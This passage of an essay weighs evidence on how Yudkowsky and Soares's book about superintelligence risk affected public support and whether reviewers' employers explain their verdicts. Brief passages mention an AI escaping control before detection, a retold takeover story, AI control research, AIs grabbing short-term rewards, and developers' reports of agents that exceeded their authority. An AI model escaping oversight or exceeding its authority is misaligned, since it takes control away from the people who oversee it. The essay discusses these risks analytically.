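| Tactics of the first group | Moderate agenda | Radical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 4.90 | 5.12 |
| Radical tactics | 5.32 | 5.17 |

Overall, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 among people who read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about moderate ones. In the second experiment, about the climate movement, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If you picked one person at random from each set of readers, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time.

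People supported the radicals themselves much less. In the first experiment, average support for the first group was 2.53 when its agenda was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate. Even if the same pattern held for AI, it would help the case for audits but hurt the case for the treaty.

But the pattern may not hold here, because the effect on support came from radical tactics. The radical agenda made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group, though it made people identify with that group somewhat more. Yudkowsky and Soares have an extreme agenda but use ordinary tactics, such as books, interviews and plans for a lawful march. The closest comparison in the table is between 4.90 and 5.12. The difference is in the hopeful direction, but if the four groups of participants were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight.

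Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to carry out air strikes on data centres under a treaty, and they don't ask readers to attack anything. But a reader who knows only the phrase "bomb the data centres" could easily take the proposal for a radical tactic.

Simpson and colleagues also pointed out that their design may favour contrast, since people read about one group straight after the other. With a longer gap, they might mix the groups up. Somebody who sees Yudkowsky on television in September and gets a letter about AI audits in March may remember only that the AI people want to shut everything down, and opponents would have had six months to encourage that impression.

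Evidence from a real campaign is also mildly encouraging. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. But attitudes to policy showed signs of polarising. Among people who initially identified little with a moderate climate group, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policies.

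Other experiments had more mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read made-up newspaper articles about protests. In a study of 485 people, about sustainable food at a British university, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In a study of 455 people, about fracking in the United States, it only lowered support for the radicals. People in the American study who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

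Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who worked on the 2022 paper, also worked on a less hopeful one with a third researcher. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found in six experiments that extreme protest made people identify less with the causes behind it. Both results can be true. A motorway blockade might make an onlooker prefer Friends of the Earth to Just Stop Oil but also make him less inclined to think of himself as an environmentalist.

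All these studies measured the opinions of ordinary people, most of whom had already heard of animal rights or climate change. Incremental AI safety work relies more on a small number of officials, company managers and donors than on the public. The contrast effect also depends on the audience knowing that a moderate group exists, and Redwood Research is not a household name anywhere, whereas Friends of the Earth is one in Britain.

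### What happened after publication

In a December 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI said that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but that there were promising signs. Millions of people had watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares. Mainstream reports on the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence. The book's supporters included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

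The endorsements show that the message can appeal to people who agree about little else, which matters for a treaty that would have to outlast several governments. They don't show how many people the book persuaded. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also endorsed the book, had been warning about the danger before it came out.

MIRI also reported that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. This is the most direct evidence that the book had an effect, because the people affected credited the book. But politicians are often polite to authors about their books, and MIRI reported these comments while asking for $6 million. It conceded that it "remains to be seen" how much would turn into action.

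A reader of the appeal asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking personally, answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but offered no measurements. MIRI planned to hire someone in 2026 to find out which messages and arguments work.

One public measurement comes from the book's website, where a page called *March to Stop Superintelligence* lets visitors pledge to march in Washington for a treaty. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, because a small march could send the wrong message. At the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 had asked for updates.

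That is a poor result for a campaign that hopes to set off a mass movement, especially since a pledge requires nothing of the signer until 99,999 other people have made one. The reason is less clear, though many readers may never have seen the page. One reader, Romy Mireo, liked the book but wished it gave ordinary people a simpler way to help. Another critic doubted that the book was a good foundation for a movement, because someone who had just finished it could say that AIs are "grown, not crafted" but couldn't explain how the growing makes them dangerous.

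The wording of the march's page may also have kept moderates away, because it explains the march by quoting the book's thesis that everyone will die. A commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, who had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, suspected that more people would join if the organisers invited everyone who opposes building superintelligence. Shlegeris and MacAskill might not march whatever the wording. But Piper wants a ban and doubts the thesis, and it would be hard to get the 100,000 people the campaign needs without readers like her.

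Opinion polls are a poor way to detect a book's effect. The survey in Piper's review showed that many Americans were already worried about AI when the book came out, so widespread worry in a later poll would not by itself show that the book had an effect. If 500,000 American adults (an invented figure) read the book and all went from unconcerned to concerned, the national figure would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, well within the three-point margin of error of a typical poll of 1,000 people. Only the publicity around the book could move a poll, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of everything else people heard about AI that year.

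The book's effect on politics is also hard to isolate. Executives and governments talked about slowing AI down far more in 2026 than before the book, but developers had meanwhile reported agents that exceeded their authority, which would have worried people even without the book.

An experiment could help answer this question. Researchers could give half the participants a few pages from the book and the other half something unrelated, then ask everyone about a bill requiring safety audits. If the effect were as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers could ask some participants straight away and others a month later, to see whether confusion replaces contrast over time.

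Even a good experiment would miss the cases that Alexander and MacAskill found most striking. One donor who could have doubled the field's philanthropic funding walked away, and a few gifted students joined because of a fan novel. If the book's largest effects are on people like these, an average over 1,600 strangers won't show them, because they will appear years later in individual careers or donations.

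## Whether reviewers' employers and institutions explain their verdicts

Some of the book's defenders suspected that its critics were motivated by more than the arguments. Mowshowitz thought fears about credibility or respectability were behind many of the attacks. Bensinger had a broader complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, in which MacAskill is a leading figure. In an exchange with Alexander, Bensinger criticised the movement's entanglement with Anthropic, especially that of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. He still thought, with high uncertainty, that effective altruism had probably made AI less dangerous on balance.

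Such suspicions suggest a simple pattern in which people close to AI companies rejected the book and outsiders backed it. The table below compares ten reviews with that pattern. In the table, a tie means a past or present job at an AI developer, a company of the reviewer's own, or a seat on a body that oversees one. An empty cell means the reviewer took no clear position.

| Reviewer | Institution at the time | Tie to a developer | View of the risk | View of AI-assisted alignment | View of the treaty | Recommends the book |
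|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Independent writer | Worked at OpenAI | Unsure of the thesis; even 1–2% is intolerable | | Supports joint limits | Yes |
| Barak | Harvard and OpenAI | Employee | Catastrophe possible, after smaller failures | Hopeful | Prefers other policies | |
| Barnett and colleagues | Mechanize | Founders | Reject the case for doom | | | |
| Robinson | Centre for Effective Altruism | Trustee at Anthropic | Serious; cites estimates of 0.4–3% | | Rejects a halt as half of a false choice | |
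| Shlegeris | Redwood Research | None | Substantial, not near-certain | Hopeful | Prefers smaller steps and an option to slow down | Yes |
| MacAskill | Forethought | None | High, not near-certain | Hopeful | Opposes a worldwide halt now | |
| Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | None | Under 25% | | About right, given the authors' beliefs | Yes |
| Piper | The Argument | None | Thesis unproven, danger too great to allow | | Wants a ban; doubts a treaty is feasible | |
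| Collier | Asterisk | None | Serious | | Distracts from other requests | No |
| Hashim | Transformer | None | Accepts the central warning | | Would stop at some point; finds the measures poorly justified | |

### The cases that fit

Barak, who works at OpenAI, disagrees with the book. So does Nina Panickssery, who works at Anthropic and found its evidence thin. The founders of Mechanize, whose business depends on AI progress, wrote the most hostile of these reviews. Piper, who has no tie to an AI developer, wants a ban.

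Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism also gave a verdict that fits his affiliations. He is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. In a Twitter thread, he thanked Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety into the mainstream but said they were wrong to treat doom as inevitable. He cited a 2022 exercise in which forecasters and AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 0.4–3%. He also complained that people were reducing the policy debate to a choice between stopping all AI development and speeding it up.

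Several readers pointed out that the book repeatedly says humanity can still avoid extinction. Shlegeris thought Robinson was massively underrating the risk of a takeover, and that this should concern anyone relying on Robinson to help Anthropic make good choices. Another critic gave Robinson some credit for at least mentioning the option of not building superintelligence now, which the critic thought Anthropic's leaders usually left out.

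But employment at a developer doesn't explain the outsiders' verdicts. As far as their reviews show, MacAskill, Collier and Shlegeris have never worked for one, yet they rejected the book's thesis as firmly as Barak did. Some of them do have ties to developers under a wider definition. Shlegeris's group, for example, designs safety methods that only help if developers adopt them, so he has a reason to stay on speaking terms with them. But if such ties count, hardly anyone who works on AI safety is an outsider, and having ties no longer predicts much about a reviewer's verdict.

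### A review by a former OpenAI employee

Adler's work history does not easily explain his verdict. He has worked on AI safety and security for nearly a decade, partly at OpenAI, yet he calls the book good and worth reading and says he learned from wrestling with its arguments.

He expected people to misunderstand it, so he listed things that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim. They don't say when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new kind of AI, or which steps it would take to kill everyone. The book calls such questions "hard calls" because small changes in the world could alter the answers. An "easy call" predicts only the outcome. You can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, or that you will lose to the chess program Stockfish, even though nobody can track every molecule or list the moves in advance.

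Adler isn't certain that the argument is right, and doesn't think readers need to be. He considers even a 1–2% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone an "absolutely outlandish" risk to accept if anyone can do something about it. The book's history of failed engineering projects made him think alignment would be harder to get right on the first try than he had supposed. Nuclear engineers know the exact rate at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for an AI.

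Adler also considers whether developers could get around having only one try by detecting that alignment had failed and switching the AI off before it could escape. But then the detection system would have to work the first time it mattered. Adler is torn, since he feels that some such arrangement ought to add a margin of safety, but he wouldn't want to rely on it with stakes this high.

Adler's time at OpenAI is most relevant to his views on policy. The book accepts that an executive might grimly conclude that his own project is the least bad of many and continue it, but says he should then state clearly that it would be better to shut down every project, including his. Adler used to make similar points to executives at OpenAI. He thought it was reasonable enough for them to keep working on superintelligence while others did, but hoped they were privately asking governments to step in. He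 wrote that if he ran a company, he would take every chance to say he hoped somebody would call the whole thing off.

In September 2025 he knew of no company that had said this in public. One reason he gives is that companies fear Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips and has a reputation for retaliating against customers who displease it. He has heard AI executives say they worry about this. Nvidia's market value had grown by nearly four trillion dollars since the release of ChatGPT, so it had a lot to lose from a halt. A year later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the industry should control its pace, which is a smaller request than ending the race.

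Adler thinks the way out is for each company to promise to stop if the others do. He was glad that activists on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked for something similar. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares's limits on chips to be stricter than many readers would like, and thinks the main drawback would be the advances that people had to give up. Investors who had just valued OpenAI at $500 billion would fight any such agreement, so he wants to find ways to offset their losses.

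Adler also defended the book against the New York Times review, which said the book never defines "superintelligence" or "intelligence". He replied with the page numbers of both definitions (4 and 20).

Two endorsements from people who had worked at OpenAI also complicate the link between employer and verdict. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had spent two years working on safety there, says on the book's website that he would like everyone who cares about the future to read it and debate its ideas. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, also supplied a favourable quotation, though he disagrees "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky. According to the roundup *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, Shear thinks the flaw in Yudkowsky's reasoning is subtle, and hopes that anyone who finds it obvious is not building AI. He argues that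 developers should not give a superintelligence a fixed goal at all, which he admits is hard to do.

### The 80,000 Hours video

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, including on jobs in AI safety, released a video presenting the book's argument to a general audience. MacAskill co-founded the nonprofit, so if institutions determined verdicts, it would probably have shared his opinion of the book.

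Aric Floyd, who presents 80,000 Hours' video about the book, found the book compelling and finished it more worried than when he started. In the video's announcement, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, he credits Yudkowsky and Soares with doing more than almost anyone else to make AI safety a recognised concern. He interviewed Soares for five hours because the team wanted to understand his whole worldview, not just a summary of it. The video retells the book's takeover story with the team's own changes.

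The team did not agree with everything in the book, and the video includes objections and points they were less confident about. They see the book's argument as one of several reasons to expect a catastrophe. They also interviewed a sitting member of Congress, President Trump's former AI adviser Dean Ball, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the three reacted very differently to the book's claims. The video's ending is more hopeful than the book's title, arguing that humanity might handle superintelligence as it has so far handled nuclear weapons on high alert.

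80,000 Hours agreed that the danger is real and the argument worth spreading, but left room for doubt about the book's near-certainty. Its institutional character shows more clearly in what it asked viewers to do. Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers to march for a treaty, while the video directs viewers to a web page about learning more, building skills and finding work where they are most needed, which a careers charity would suggest for almost any problem.

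### What developers' own staff say

In December 2025 the same organisation's podcast ran a long interview by Wiblin with Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is much more optimistic. Shah wasn't reviewing the book, but he rejected a central part of its case. He knows of no argument good enough to make him expect catastrophic misalignment by default, though he thinks it is plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, which is why he does his job.

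One of his reasons is that developers reward AIs for tasks that last a week at most. He therefore expects AIs to learn to grab short-term rewards, and thinks they are less likely to develop the long-range ambitions that would make power useful. He accepts that something might go wrong when AIs first become able to take over, but thinks people can practise on most of the underlying problems now.

Shah is also hopeful about AI-assisted alignment. Much alignment research consists of finding what goes wrong in current models, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few, and running ordinary experiments to fix it. That looks very similar to research on making AIs more capable, so an AI that speeds up one should speed up the other, provided a company will commit the computing power. He worries more about governance, which needs different skills and attracts people who may not want to use AI.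 If he had to change careers, speeding up governance work would be one of his top two choices.

A DeepMind salary could be influencing this judgement. But Shlegeris and MacAskill have similar hopes without the salary, and Shah told Wiblin that Redwood Research's work on AI control had probably been more useful to DeepMind than any other outside research. The people who share these hopes also share a research programme, which spans companies and nonprofits.

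Other employees are much more frightened. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quotes Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher still at Anthropic, as saying that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe" it. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. That is above MacAskill's range of 1–10% for existential risk, even though Hubinger's figure covers a shorter period and only extinction. Novara Media also reports that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns. Turner wrote that plenty of people in the field think their own work could kill everyone.

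Another DeepMind employee guessed in a talk at their old university that the chance of extinction was at least 10%. They did not think it was a hard computer science problem to make an AI prioritise the goals its developers intended.

None of these people were reviewing the book, and a high estimate of the risk does not imply support for the book's proposed treaty. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon never said what anyone is supposed to do about the risk. But these statements do show that people can work for a developer and still believe in the danger.

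### Which column predicts the view of the treaty

Nine of the ten reviews in the table take some position on the treaty or a halt. Five oppose it (Barak, Robinson, Shlegeris, MacAskill and Collier), and the other four support it, want something similar, or are sympathetic to it. A tie to a developer does little to predict a reviewer's position, since two of the three reviewers with ties are opposed, as are three of the six without.

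Reviewers' views of the risk explain their verdicts no better than their employers do. Adler thinks a 1–2% chance of extinction is enough to justify joint limits. Robinson cites estimates as high as 3% and agrees that most people would not accept even a 0.3% chance of losing everyone they love, but he does not want a halt. Recommending the book does not predict support for the treaty either, since Shlegeris recommends the book but dislikes the treaty.

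Hope for AI-assisted alignment is the best predictor of a reviewer's position on the treaty. All three reviewers who expressed this hope oppose the treaty. Their opposition makes sense because the treaty would forbid training the successor models their plan depends on, which they would see as the main route to safety. People who expect the plan to fail would lose nothing by giving it up.

But there are only three of them, and if we picked three of the nine reviewers at random, all three would oppose the treaty about one time in eight. The evidence is even weaker because we noticed the pattern after comparing several columns.

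The reviewers were also self-selected. People who agreed with the book had less reason to write a long essay about it, and those who said nothing about AI-assisted alignment may hold views that don't fit the pattern. Employees have an extra reason to keep quiet, since they could lose their jobs for publicly calling for their own company to be shut down. The staff who do speak publicly may be mostly those who are comfortable with their employer's position and those who have just left. Ten reviews like these can count against a simple theory, but they cannot establish what caused anyone's opinion.

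### Which came first, the job or the belief

If a much larger sample showed that company staff were more hostile to the treaty, there would be at least three possible explanations.

One explanation is that employment shapes belief. In his recommendation of the book, Matthew Yglesias wrote that people who once agreed with its warning now run most of the leading AI companies, and that rivalry and commercial pressure led them to set their concerns aside without resolving them. Adler describes a slightly different effect, in which fear of a supplier stops executives from saying what they may privately believe. His own case is slight evidence against the first explanation, because he says he was already making these arguments while he worked at OpenAI.

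Belief may also shape the choice of employer. Coxon and Turner left their companies because of what they thought about the danger. Dean Ball, by contrast, joined OpenAI after his part in the 80,000 Hours video. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he sees a society as a vast number of people working out in parallel how to handle each new ability of AI, so he expects policy to become brittle if a few officials make the decisions. Someone with that opinion would probably dislike MIRI's treaty wherever he worked.

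Employer and opinion match most closely at MIRI itself, where Bensinger, Harms and Scher all work. All three defended the book. Bensinger notes on his profile that he speaks for himself and not necessarily for MIRI, "Though we agree about an awful lot." It's more natural to think that he works at MIRI because he agrees with it than that his salary determined his opinion. Anyone who gives him that benefit of the doubt should be willing to give it to Barak and Shah too.

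The third explanation is that reviewers' earlier views on how AI would develop led to both their jobs and their verdicts. Shlegeris is the best example. He once shared what he took to be Yudkowsky and Soares's view, that weaker AIs would hardly change the world before superintelligence arrived. About five years before the book came out, he began to change his mind about the speed of AI progress and came to expect a period in which AIs are powerful but not yet superintelligent.

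Spending a career on getting useful work out of AIs that nobody fully trusts makes little sense unless there will be such a period, in which case it could be the most valuable work available. Shlegeris helped to found Redwood Research in 2021, soon after he began to change his mind about this. His main objection to the book rests on the same expectation, so that belief could have led him to both his present job and his verdict, with no AI company involved.

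His account doesn't settle the matter, because it is his own recollection and he may also have found the new view easier to hold once he had colleagues who shared it. He says that his main complaints about the book match those of most people whose ideas on AI safety he respects, but people tend to respect others' ideas partly because they agree with them. Similarly, when Jeffrey Ladish said that the book's view was not extreme, Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, replied that this was no surprise because Ladish had long held the same view.

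If the third explanation is right, evidence about how AI develops should change more reviewers' verdicts than a new job would. A commenter on Shlegeris's review cited such evidence in 2025. AIs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without yet having much larger effects on the economy, and the commenter thought this should surprise Shlegeris more than it surprised Yudkowsky and Soares.

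A study that followed people over time could distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could ask 200 new graduates whether they support a halt, then ask again three years later, when half work at AI companies and half at nonprofits (the numbers here are invented). If jobs shape beliefs, support might start at 50% in both groups and fall to 30% among company staff. If beliefs shape the choice of job, support among future company staff would already be 30% before they started work. It would also start at 30% if expectations about how AI will develop shape both beliefs and job choice, but then the gap between the groups would disappear among graduates with the same expectations.
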